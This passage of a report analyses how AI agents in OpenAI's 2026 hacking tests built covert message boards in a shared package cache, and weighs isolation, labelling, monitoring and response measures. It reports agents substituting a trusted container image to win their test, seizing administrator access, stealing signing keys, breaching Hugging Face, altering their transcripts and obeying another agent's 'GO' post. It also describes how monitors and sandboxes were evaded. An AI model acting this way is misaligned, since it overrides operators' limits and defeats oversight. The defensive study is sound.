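Complete separation sacrifices more of the cache's benefit. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) proves that if customers cannot detect one another's use of a cache, none of them can benefit from it. As with a package cache, the faster reply that makes the cache useful also breaks noninterference. The provider can still save on computing by reusing the stored work and delaying each reply until it would have been ready without the cache.

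Two agents could in principle signal through a shared prompt cache, but they could pass little information this way. The receiver can only guess a text and check whether someone has already sent it. In a controlled test, Sun and colleagues recovered eight words in a row, each from a known list of four, for a total of 16 bits.

A cache of finished answers can carry far more information than a prompt cache. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes systems that save an answer for one user and reuse it when another asks something similar. The researchers found that an attacker could choose the answer that another user's agent received. Because an agent plans its next steps from such answers, one wrong entry can redirect the rest of its task. For a defender, an answer cache is therefore more like a memory store than a prompt cache.

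### The substituted image in OpenAI's cache

In the audits, people tested caches on purpose, but in July 2026 an agent at OpenAI tampered with one without being asked to. The cache was in Artifactory, the package repository that also held the agents' message boards. It stored packages and container images, which are the sets of files from which containers start.

From 9 July, the agent exploited a previously unknown flaw that made Artifactory fetch an image from an outside account and store it under the name of a trusted one. Related runs had uploaded the necessary files to that account. According to OpenAI, the agent wanted the target machine in its own hacking test to start from the substituted image, which would have given it control of the machine it was supposed to break into.

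OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked, but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image. So the first two of the five steps from one run to another succeeded, and there is no sign of the third. The agent was trying to complete its test, so this was reward hacking rather than an attempt to reach a later instance. But the cache would have supplied the same image to anything that requested the trusted one, including unrelated runs.

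A substituted image is more dangerous than a note in that ordinary software would have started it automatically, whereas a model has to understand a note and decide to follow it. Signing and version pinning address the failure here, which was that a trusted name no longer guaranteed the content behind it.

In a second case, on 13 July, agents got Artifactory to store a software package they had published, as part of an attack that let them run their own code on the repository. Unlike in the first case, the stored item had an effect, because Artifactory itself processed it.

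### Comparing the stores

A registry's rules partly determine how easily a defender can trace a record. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) explains that npm and PyPI accept packages from almost anyone after light checks, while CRAN, a registry for the R programming language, imposes strict manual review. Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires a cryptographic signature on each package.

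The table compares these stores with the memory stores and websites that agents have also used. Its last column covers only cases where a model used the store to help or influence other runs or systems without anyone telling it to.

| Store | Who can write | Who reads | How long records last | Is authorship recorded? | Unprompted use by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public package repositories | Almost anyone on npm and PyPI | Developers and agents that install packages | Until someone removes them | By account, and sometimes by signature | Yes, OpenAI's agents used an outside account |
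| Skills on ClawHub | Anyone who publishes there | Agents that install the skill | Until removal, though installed copies can remain | By account, with a version history | No documented case |
| Tool descriptions | The server's operator | Every model connected to the server | Until the operator changes them | The registry names the server but keeps no versions of the descriptions | No documented case |
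| Memory stores | The agent, unless the store is read-only | Later and parallel sessions | Until someone edits or deletes them | Fully in Anthropic's service, less so in some others | Yes, in tests |
| OpenAI's package cache | Any run that could install packages | Any run with access | Until OpenAI cleared or rebuilt it | Poorly, since many runs shared a login until early July | Yes |
| Prompt caches | Any customer who sends a prompt | Customers whom the provider does not separate | For a limited time | Not in anything another customer can see | No documented case |
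| Public websites | Anyone the site allows | Anyone | Until the owner clears the page and its history | By a name the writer chooses, sometimes with a network address | Yes |

Among the stores with no documented unprompted use, only ClawHub has many confirmed attacks in the wild, apparently by people. The evidence on malicious tool descriptions and shared prompt caches comes from researchers' tests. Researchers also planted most of the harmful text in the memory stores, but GPT-6 Astra and an early version of Claude Opus 4 wrote the entries themselves when tested.

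Models have mostly used stores they could already access during ordinary work. An agent that could install a package could also write to OpenAI's cache, but publishing a skill or running a tool server usually requires an account and a separate decision. These requirements are a weak barrier, since an agent in AISI's test left GitHub accounts for others to use, and OpenAI's agents uploaded files using login details they had found online. Developers may also remove the barrier by asking agents to maintain their tools. Such an agent could rewrite a tool's description as part of its job, and the registry would still list the developer as the publisher.

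## How well isolation works

In July 2026, OpenAI repaired its package repository, which accidentally tested one form of isolation. Agents soon built a new message board on the repository.

### What the July repair changed

On 5 July, OpenAI staff investigating the repository's outage found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI replaced the installation, and the rebuilt repository came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. By the end of that day, OpenAI had also removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the paths agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request they could send. OpenAI's table of events shows how long agents took to regain what they had lost.

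| What agents regained | When (UTC) | Time since the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| A message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 63 hours |
| Administrator access | 13 July, 08:46 | Just over 7 days |

The tests themselves resumed at some point on 7 July, so the board appeared after 16 to 40 hours of testing.

The repair worked best against the problem it was meant to solve, which was agents making themselves administrators. To do so again, they had to find a new flaw, and several attempts failed first. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also erased the message board, but only as a side effect, and the leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the board was.

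The new repository was still shared, and agents could still write to it through another function by creating directories whose names other agents could read. OpenAI says that these requests needed no login, so removing the shared login made no difference. Wijk and colleagues say instead that the requests needed the minimal permissions for installing packages, but any run with access to the repository would have had those too.

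JFrog, which makes the repository software, says in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast patching helps against flaws such as the one that gave agents administrator access, but it does little about a function that works as designed and happens to let one user see what another has done. JFrog also advises operators to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. That advice is more useful than fast patching for closing message boards.

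The repair removed a login and blocked known weak paths, but it did not separate the runs. It was not a clean experiment, because OpenAI had trained the experimental model while the old board was in use. A model without that history might have taken longer to build a new board.

After discovering the wider attack on 19 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It then blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from their environment.

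### Preventing a run from writing

A less drastic option is to make a shared store read-only. The server lets agents open documents but rejects any request to change one, so the protection does not depend on the model's cooperation. The equivalent for packages is a fixed snapshot, a set of approved packages that the operator assembles before any run starts. Every run gets the same set, whatever other runs request.

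An ordinary package cache isn't read-only in this sense, even if agents have no permission to upload to it, because each request for a new package changes what the cache holds. An operator can check for such effects with Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test.

Agents that can only install packages from a snapshot will complete fewer tasks, because some packages will be missing. Suppose a task needs 20 packages and each has a 99% chance of being in the snapshot, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are there is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five would lack at least one package. Somebody also has to keep the snapshot up to date, and until they do, agents will be using old versions with known faults. If memory is read-only, agents cannot save what they learn.

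This measure fails when a request that looks like a read actually writes. The agents on the German wiki exploited this flaw. OpenAI's web cache, which was meant to give some runs controlled access to internet content, had a similar problem. On 26 May, agents sent requests through it that created a repository and a small application on Hugging Face. An operator therefore has to check what a request does at its destination as well as how the service labels it.

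### Making records disappear

A disposable environment is one that the operator deletes, along with everything stored in it, when the run ends. This completely stopped harmful text from spreading in the AgentWorm experiments, where the text had nowhere else to persist. The drawback is that each new run has to set up its tools again and cannot use files from the last one.

Deleting the environment does not remove what an agent has stored elsewhere. In July, OpenAI's agents used an account on an outside platform to store login details and attack files, and OpenAI had to preserve and remove that material separately. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache. They did not need to keep a program running inside the repository because they could create new administrator credentials at any time.

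Expiry dates limit how long a record remains in a store that has to outlast individual runs. In the earlier example, 40 later sessions read each note, and R, the average number of new sessions that each adopting session produces, was 1.2. If those reads are spread evenly over 30 days and notes expire after 7, about 9 sessions read each note. R then falls to 0.28, and the idea dies out.

The calculation assumes that nobody saves the idea again. Yang and colleagues found that memory systems often stored new copies of a planted instruction after a session had used it, and an ordinary expiry period would restart with each copy. The operator can prevent this by giving every copy the date of its oldest source, but that requires good records of where each copy came from. Expiry also removes useful lessons along with harmful ones, and does little against agents running at the same time.

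Deletion can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI took the first repository offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage, so investigators could still study the messages after agents had lost access to them. Operators should likewise keep copies of expired memories where no run can read them.

### Keeping runs from finding one another

If the operator gives each run its own credential, the server can tell the runs apart. It can then keep a separate section of the cache for each run and show each run only its own entries. It can also cut off one run without disrupting the others.

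Complete separation wastes a lot of capacity. If 1,000 runs each need the same 2 gigabytes of packages, separate caches download 2,000 gigabytes instead of 2. A company can avoid most of this duplication by serving common packages from a fixed snapshot and giving each run a private cache for the rest. Sun and colleagues estimated that a similar arrangement for prompt caches adds little overhead, which suggests that such compromises can work efficiently, although package caches may behave differently.

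Separate credentials don't isolate runs if some function never checks them, as happened in July, or if the runs can make contact elsewhere. In AISI's test, agents on separate virtual machines still found one another's accounts on GitHub.

A sandbox can also contain clues about who else has used the system. For AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The study did not examine messages between runs, but OpenAI's agents first noticed one another through similar incidental traces, the packages that other runs had requested.

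### Limiting what a record can make an agent do

Isolation does little to stop an agent from understanding a message once it has found one, particularly if an instance of the same model wrote it. Defenders can still limit what the agent does after reading it.

#### Signing and pinning

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. To pin a tool, the operator reviews it and records its hash, and the agent's software then refuses any version that does not match. A publisher can also sign a file by attaching a signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. The recipient can then check where the file came from and that nobody has altered it since.

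An agent put a substitute image in OpenAI's cache under a trusted name. Pinning would have helped, because a request for the original image by its hash would have failed as long as the hash was checked outside the compromised cache.

Pinning servers requires repeated review. At the rate of change that Bharti measured in the Model Context Protocol's registry, a company that pinned 100 servers would have about 12 changes to examine each month. It would also need to pin the tool descriptions that each live server sends.

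Signatures are only as secure as the keys used to make them. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens, and forged administrator credentials that Artifactory accepted. The operator should keep signing keys on a system that no run can reach. A valid signature also does not show that the contents are safe. If a company asks a misaligned agent to maintain a tool, the agent can put a harmful change into a correctly signed update.

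#### Treating stored text as data

Software can warn a model that a saved note is information to consider, not an instruction. AAIF reports a controlled test by Shub Argha of the company Arcade.dev in which telling the model that stored context came from another agent reduced one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. AAIF calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary" because the model can still ignore the warning.

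The July agents often failed to distinguish information from permission. According to OpenAI, one agent paused while preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should make such mistakes rarer but cannot rule them out.

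*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a stricter design with two models. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. A harmful note can then mislead the quarantined model but cannot make it call a tool. The drawback is that many notes are useful because they change what an agent does. In the sales summary example, a note saying that regions.csv has moved helps only if an agent opens a different folder.

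### Information-flow labels

Information-flow labels let agents use such notes while limiting what the notes can affect. The system attaches two labels to each piece of information, one for who may read it and one for what sources influenced it. When an agent combines pieces x and y, the labels combine as follows:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

sources(x and y) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

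When two pieces of data are combined, only someone allowed to read both may read the result, and the result's label lists every source of either piece. Ordinary software keeps the labels and enforces the rules, so a model cannot bypass them through persuasion. In the sales summary example, this could work as follows.

1. Run A saves the note that regions.csv has moved. The system labels it with A as its source and A as its only permitted reader.
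2. Run B asks for the note. The software holds the request because B is not a permitted reader, and asks a reviewer.
3. The reviewer checks the note and adds B as a reader. The source is still A.
4. B reads the note, and the system adds A to the sources of B's context. Anything B writes from then on has the same label.
5. B opens the archive folder, which the company's rules allow. If B then tried to change a supplier's bank details, the software would block it, because payments may depend only on the user's instructions.
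6. B saves a summary. Run C cannot read it without another approval, because its permitted readers are only A and B.

The last step stops copies of A's text from reaching C under B's name, even if B rewords the text completely. The system should also hide the note's title from B until the reviewer approves it, since a title can be a message. The labels only cover stores that the system controls, so they would not have applied to directory names in a package cache that nobody had thought to label.

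#### What labels cost

An agent that reads many sources soon accumulates restrictions on who may read its output. Suppose B bases a report on ten notes, and each independently has a 95% chance of allowing C to read it. C may read the report only if all ten notes allow it, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the way language models process everything in their context together, which makes it hard to tell which source influenced a particular sentence. Labelling the whole context is safe but blocks legitimate work. An alternative is to estimate how much information about each source an output contains. This allows more work to proceed, but it relies on judgement instead of a firm rule.

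*SPA* explains that FIDES, a system published in 2025, labels the whole context by combining the labels of everything its planning model has seen. It then checks each tool call against the combined label and blocks calls that break the tool's policy. CaMeL, also from 2025, has one model write a program from the user's request alone and tracks where each value in the program came from. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, with guaranteed security. An undefended system completed 84%, so protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth.

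*Language-Based Agent Control* describes a newer system, ELBA, that relaxes the two-model design. A subordinate agent may still use tools after it reads untrusted text, but only those that the labels permit. The researchers compared ELBA with CaMeL on 105 pairings of a user's task with an attack in a simulated Slack workspace. Even with the policies switched off, ELBA failed some tasks, mostly because the model refused to do them. A raw completion rate can therefore overstate how many failures the labels cause, and a fair comparison has to run the same system with and without them.

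AgentDojo tests attacks by outsiders, not notes from other runs. The labels should work just as well on a misaligned agent's notes, because they depend on where text came from and not on why somebody wrote it. But people could have to review considerably more requests in a company whose agents use one another's notes all day. If 500 runs a day each asked for four notes from other runs, reviewing the 2,000 requests at a minute each would take 33 hours, or about four full-time reviewers. The reviewers might also start to approve requests without reading them. Companies could reduce the load by approving harmless categories in advance, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions recent work on planning tasks so that they need fewer approvals.

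### The rebuilt environments

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's new design assumes that agents will sometimes break into whatever they can reach. High-risk runs execute code in virtual machines and can contact only approved destinations. They are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached internet service that some work requires. Two layers restrict their network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of computers. Other controls prevent a run from changing its own restrictions. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that the runs can still contact.

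Several layers help only if they fail independently. If each of three controls fails 10% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that a shared service lets agents bypass all three, the overall failure rate rises to about 2.1%, or 21 times as high. Artifactory was such a service in July, because the runs could not contact the internet themselves but Artifactory could contact it for them.

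The changes delayed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of training and test runs for its Astra model had yet to move to the new environment.

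OpenAI says it attacked its own environments during the pause to look for weaknesses and is developing continuous automated tests. Its technical report describes what the new design is intended to do but gives no results on whether separate runs can still exchange messages. The cached internet service deserves particular attention because agents misused an earlier web cache in May. The service is a shared store if one run's requests can change what another run sees there.

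#### The AI Security Institute and Anthropic

AISI's problem was different because it had deliberately given its agents open internet access. In its August incident report, AISI promised detailed network controls for its simulated hacking exercises, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. Staff would also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had tightened its controls on internet access by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluations. These controls should make it much harder for agents to leave accounts for one another on GitHub, but an approved website that accepts posts would give them the same opportunity.

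Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a stricter default for outside testers, in which a hacking evaluation has no outside connection except to the model itself and testers verify this before every evaluation. It also recommends that they ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision. Anthropic learned that checking matters from three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems because an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told it had none.

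Anthropic also used automated monitors to search records of its own recent evaluations. The monitors found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources, but they did find several configuration mistakes that models had used. These results are better evidence of isolation than a design document, although the monitors could have missed breaches they weren't able to recognise. The results also suggest that a sandbox is more likely to fail because it is misconfigured than because a model breaks through its boundary.

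AISI's SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can break out of a container, but not whether separate runs can pass messages to each other. Agents wrote on OpenAI's message boards and left accounts on GitHub without needing to break out. A more direct test would adapt the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, giving each of two supposedly separate runs half of a problem and asking them to find any way to combine their results. If they succeeded more often than runs on physically separate systems, the isolation would have failed.

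### The case for an authorised channel

The safest arrangement would give every run a blank sandbox and no contact with other runs, but companies are unlikely to accept this everywhere because memory and teamwork are too useful to give up. OpenAI already applies different rules to different work. Most of its training and test runs are supposed to be isolated, but in some, an agent may use an official tool to pass parts of a job to a few other agents.

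An authorised channel can be much easier to control than a general-purpose store. The server can attach the sender's identity to each message, so that no agent can post under another's name, which the July agents could do. It can also keep a log that agents cannot edit, and can deliver messages only within one job. If a company divides 1,000 runs into teams of five, a note can reach at most four other runs. With 0.1 notes per run and a 30% chance of adoption, R would be at most 0.12.

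The operator can also limit what a message contains. AAIF describes a proposal from the company Terzo in which each agent publishes a summary of its decisions and current state, and other agents see only that summary and can't search the agent's database. In the sales example, the summary could be a form on which an agent picks one of 2,000 documents and one of 16 status codes. The form would carry about 15 bits (11 for the document and 4 for the status code), while a 200-character field with 64 possible symbols could carry up to 1,200. However, 15 bits are still enough for a pointer to a harmful document that the recipient already has permission to open.

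An authorised channel might also remove some of the reasons for building an unauthorised one. In the first known message in OpenAI's repository, an agent asked for a file that the task's designers had left out. If the agent could have reported the missing file to a person, and got credit for doing so, it would have had less need to ask strangers. OpenAI is now extending its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved in principle.

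The main objection to giving agents an official channel is that practice using it may teach them to look for others. OpenAI believes its agents' improvised communication began this way. A misaligned model could also send harmless messages through the official channel and the rest through another, so an official channel does not remove the need to close unintended ones.

Comparing models trained with and without an official channel would show whether the channel teaches that habit. Giving some runs of each model a way to report missing files would show how much of the messaging was just a search for help.

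## How well monitoring works

An operator can still stop agents that get around their isolation if somebody notices what they are doing, understands why it matters and has the authority to end the run. OpenAI's record from 2026 includes failures at each of these steps.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before it shut down the July tests.

| Date | Warning | Response |
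|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network | Responders found the message board but advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package repository's outage | OpenAI rebuilt the repository |
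| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the repository | OpenAI stopped the runs |

Nobody saw the messages at first. An agent posted a request for help in the repository on 12 May, and OpenAI's earliest reported sighting of a message board came two weeks later.

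Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, points out that the internal team saw the board a month before the June alert. The June responders correctly traced the probing to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the repository both to exchange messages and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff let the test continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the repository the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the outage.

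Even then, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board, although the company's own responders had identified it eight days earlier. The information had not reached the people who needed it, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped.

After the rebuild, OpenAI again stopped seeing the messages. Agents had a new board on 8 July, and OpenAI reports no alert from its own tools for almost 11 days. Hugging Face discovered the attack first. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. It made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on an outside platform.

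The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before the incident. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. Business Standard's version of the story (2026), under the same title, adds that the employees feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, not on research runs like these.

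### Scanning stores for unusual writes

The most direct method is to check what agents put in a shared store. In a package cache, for example, software can compare each entry with the public registries and flag any that do not match a real package. It can also flag sudden jumps in the number of entries.

Either check would very likely have revealed the July board. The part of the cache that held the board had about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues sampled the rest and estimated that more than 90% came from agents cheating on hacking tasks, while fewer than 5% looked like normal use. An employee who opened the listing at random would probably have seen that something was wrong.

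The first message, on 12 May, was a single odd file in a busy repository, but a strict rule could still have caught it. Agents needed the repository only to install packages, so OpenAI could have set an alert for any file an agent wrote there. The alert would have gone off on 20 April, three weeks before the first message, when an agent wrote the first such file that OpenAI knows of.

Strict rules like these do not suit memory stores, because agents are supposed to write notes there. A scanner has to classify the text by its meaning, and an agent can hide a message in ordinary content.

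#### When most alarms are false

Suppose agents write a million entries a day to a company's shared stores, and 10 of these are illicit messages. A scanner catches 90% of the illicit entries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it produces

true flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Although the scanner correctly clears 99.9% of ordinary entries, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of review a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers.

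The company can do much better by grouping the flags by run. Suppose the entries come from 10,000 runs that write 100 each, and a single run wrote all 10 illicit messages. If false flags fall at random, only one or two of the other runs will collect three or more flags a day, while the run that wrote the illicit messages will almost certainly do so. Reviewers can then start with two or three runs instead of 1,009 separate flags. In practice, false flags would cluster more than this, because a run with an unusual but legitimate job might trigger dozens. Grouping fails if the illicit messages come from ten different runs.

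The investigators got false alarms when they searched for rare behaviour. They searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, and three to six of the 10 results were genuine. They could check 10 results by hand, but a company that monitors every run might have thousands to check.

On the July board, by contrast, illicit entries outnumbered ordinary ones, so nearly every flag would have been correct. Scanning is therefore much better at finding an established message board than at finding the first note, which an operator would most like to catch.

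### Recording who wrote each entry

An operator can group flags by run only if the store records which run wrote each entry. OpenAI's repository could not record this reliably while many runs shared a login. The names on the July messages did not reliably identify the run either, because agents chose the names and could post under someone else's.

Monitoring also depends on accurate times, because an error of several hours could reverse the apparent order of a message and the action it supposedly prompted. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock, for example in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from nearby ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but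 the largest error was about nine hours. The test also over-represented parts of the record with many known times.

The operator can avoid this reconstruction by having the server stamp every entry with the time and the identity of the run that wrote it. The server should also log reads, because otherwise an investigator can see that a note existed but not which runs read it. With authorship records, the investigator can find the transcript of the run that wrote a message, but the records don't show whether the message is harmful or why the agent wrote it.

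### Matching messages to transcripts

An investigator who finds the transcript action that produced a message can tell who wrote it and often why. A message that matches no recorded action deserves attention because it may have come from a run with incomplete records, an outsider or a rogue deployment.

An operator can estimate how many messages have no known writer by checking a random sample. Suppose all 100 messages in a sample trace to known runs. If a share p of all messages were untraceable, the chance of this result would be

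(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If the untraced share p is 3%, the chance of this result is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. A larger share would make it even less likely, so the operator can be about 95% confident that the untraced share is below 3%.

In the actual investigation, 99 of 100 sampled messages were traced to a known agent. The best estimate of the untraced share is therefore 1%, and the same method gives an upper limit of about 4.7%, or about 3,300 messages on a board with 70,000.

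A sample like this measures how complete the records are, but it is a poor way to find one hidden run. If a rogue deployment wrote 10 of the 70,000 messages, a sample of 100 would have about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. An operator who wants to rule out a rogue deployment has to match every message to a run, which is practical if the server records the run's identity with each one.

A match can also be missing because the searcher overlooked it. Early in the investigation, Wijk and colleagues looked for the writers of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found three in the transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. Matching also covers only the stores that the operator knows about, so it would have revealed nothing about the German wiki until somebody found the wiki.

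### Decoy tripwires

A decoy tripwire is an item that no legitimate task has reason to use, such as a fake password. If anyone tries it, the operator receives an alert. Tripwires should raise far fewer false alarms than a text scanner, since an agent doing its assigned work would rarely touch a decoy. OpenAI says it is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated tests of whether its controls still work, but it has not reported how well they perform.

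Decoys are well suited to catching agents that collect login details and pass them on, as the July agents did. The operator can put a different fake password in each sandbox. If a run tries a password planted in another sandbox, information has almost certainly crossed between the two, and the operator learns this without having to find the channel.

An agent that only asks for help, as the first one did in May, would not set off such an alarm. A capable agent may also recognise a decoy and leave it alone, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that runs are isolated.

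### Monitoring agents' reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's monitors check the reasoning together with the agent's actions for behaviour such as deception, cheating and attempts to get around safeguards. Since the incident, the company has extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its leading models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

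This method would have suited the July agents, which planned openly. The main board's founder spelled out the idea of communicating through the cache before it posted its first message, so a monitor could have raised an alarm before the store contained anything to scan. The reasoning also helps a reviewer tell a request for help from a harmless test file, which can be hard to do from the entry alone.

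The agents' openness may have depended on how OpenAI trained them. Wijk and colleagues note that the company tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, and suggest that the agents may have learned to reason without regard to whether a scorer would read it. A developer that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could teach its models to leave their plans out of that reasoning. Newer models may also be better at evading monitors.

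Even an accurate record of an agent's reasoning may contain no plan to communicate. In the case of the stray file of 8 May, a monitor could have flagged the agent's attempt to get around the internet restriction but would have found no intention to leave anything for another agent.

OpenAI's coding product also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks only actions that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. In preliminary tests on recorded runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But writing to the message boards needed no elevated permissions, so auto-review might have stopped many of the break-ins without checking the messages that helped agents plan them.

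#### A test in hindsight

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's table of events, Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data to an agent at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had had internet access for about two days and a message board for a day and a half. Staff could still have prevented the breach by stopping the runs.

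OpenAI made this claim after it knew what the agents had done. A monitor that developers improve after studying an incident should do well on that incident but may do worse on one that looks different. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so the important alert might have arrived among hundreds of false ones.

The claim is also only about whether OpenAI would have seen the activity. Staff received a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and correctly identified a message board. A page one day before the breach would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently.

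OpenAI could test the monitor more fairly by keeping its settings fixed and running it on incidents not used to design it, such as when agents left accounts on GitHub during AISI's test. It would also need to count false alarms on ordinary runs. To test its responders too, OpenAI could place two cooperating test agents among its normal runs without telling them, and measure how long they take to stop the agents.

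### How far to trust transcripts and AI analysts

Reasoning monitors and message matching both depend on transcripts, and the July transcripts had gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that container resets erased the record of 3–4% of what agents did after they found the main board. Some transcripts also ended early. Agents had altered some transcripts, and the investigators' search for these changes missed some of them.

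An operator can find some gaps in monitoring by comparing two independent records, such as a repository's log and the transcripts of agents' runs. If the log shows a request that does not appear in any transcript, either a transcript is incomplete or an unknown run made the request. The comparison works only if agents cannot change both records, so the operator should keep the repository's log on a separate system.

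Monitoring also requires reading the transcripts. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every part of them for 12 kinds of behaviour and rate each example it found from 1 to 5. Other agents running the same model then read the top-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports.

The results depended heavily on how the investigators defined the behaviour. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own records. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other attempts to tamper with the scorer, put the figure at around 50%. A company that changes its monitor's instructions could therefore record twice or half as many incidents even if its agents' behaviour stays the same.

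The AI analysts could also be too forgiving. One reviewed an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code and did not make clear that the change's harmless-sounding description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A second opinion from the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. A person or an unrelated model would be a more independent check.

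Operators can measure an AI analyst's honest errors by planting known cases. If it finds 45 of 50 planted messages, it probably catches about 90% of similar real ones. This test is less reassuring if the analyst is misaligned, because an analyst that could tell planted messages from real ones could report only the planted ones. The investigators could not rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors.

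### Who can stop a run, and how quickly

Agents can do a lot of damage while people decide how to respond. In the Hugging Face attack, they took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A team that checked its alerts once a day could have missed the entire escalation.

OpenAI's own systems suffered a similar delay on 19 July.

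| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in the repository |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

The response took five hours and 34 minutes, during which the agents made most of their gains. The secrets they read included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. Such credentials might let agents interfere with monitoring, so an operator should store these credentials where no run can reach them.

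OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after one of its reasoning monitors flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the run. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under these deadlines, responders on 19 July would have paused the runs by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets.

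In June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under these rules, a run must now pause after a severe alert unless staff can show that the alert is false. The June alert was real, and the responders knew it. Whether they would stop the run today depends on how serious OpenAI considers a message board. The company is developing severity levels that will set the response to each kind of behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between runs. If it gives message boards a low level, staff could again let a run continue.

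OpenAI cannot treat every flag as severe. In the earlier example, the scanner produced about 1,000 false flags a day. Spending 30 minutes on each would take staff 500 hours a day and repeatedly interrupt legitimate work. But if only severe alerts page someone, a polite request for a missing file will probably wait for review, even though a message board is easiest to stop when it has only one message. A company could respond to minor flags automatically, for example by suspending one run's permission to write to the shared store until someone has checked it.

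OpenAI also plans to assign clear responsibility for decisions such as pausing a run or isolating a system, and to name the teams that must take part. This addresses the failure in early July, when responders knew about the board but leaders did not. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff do not respond.

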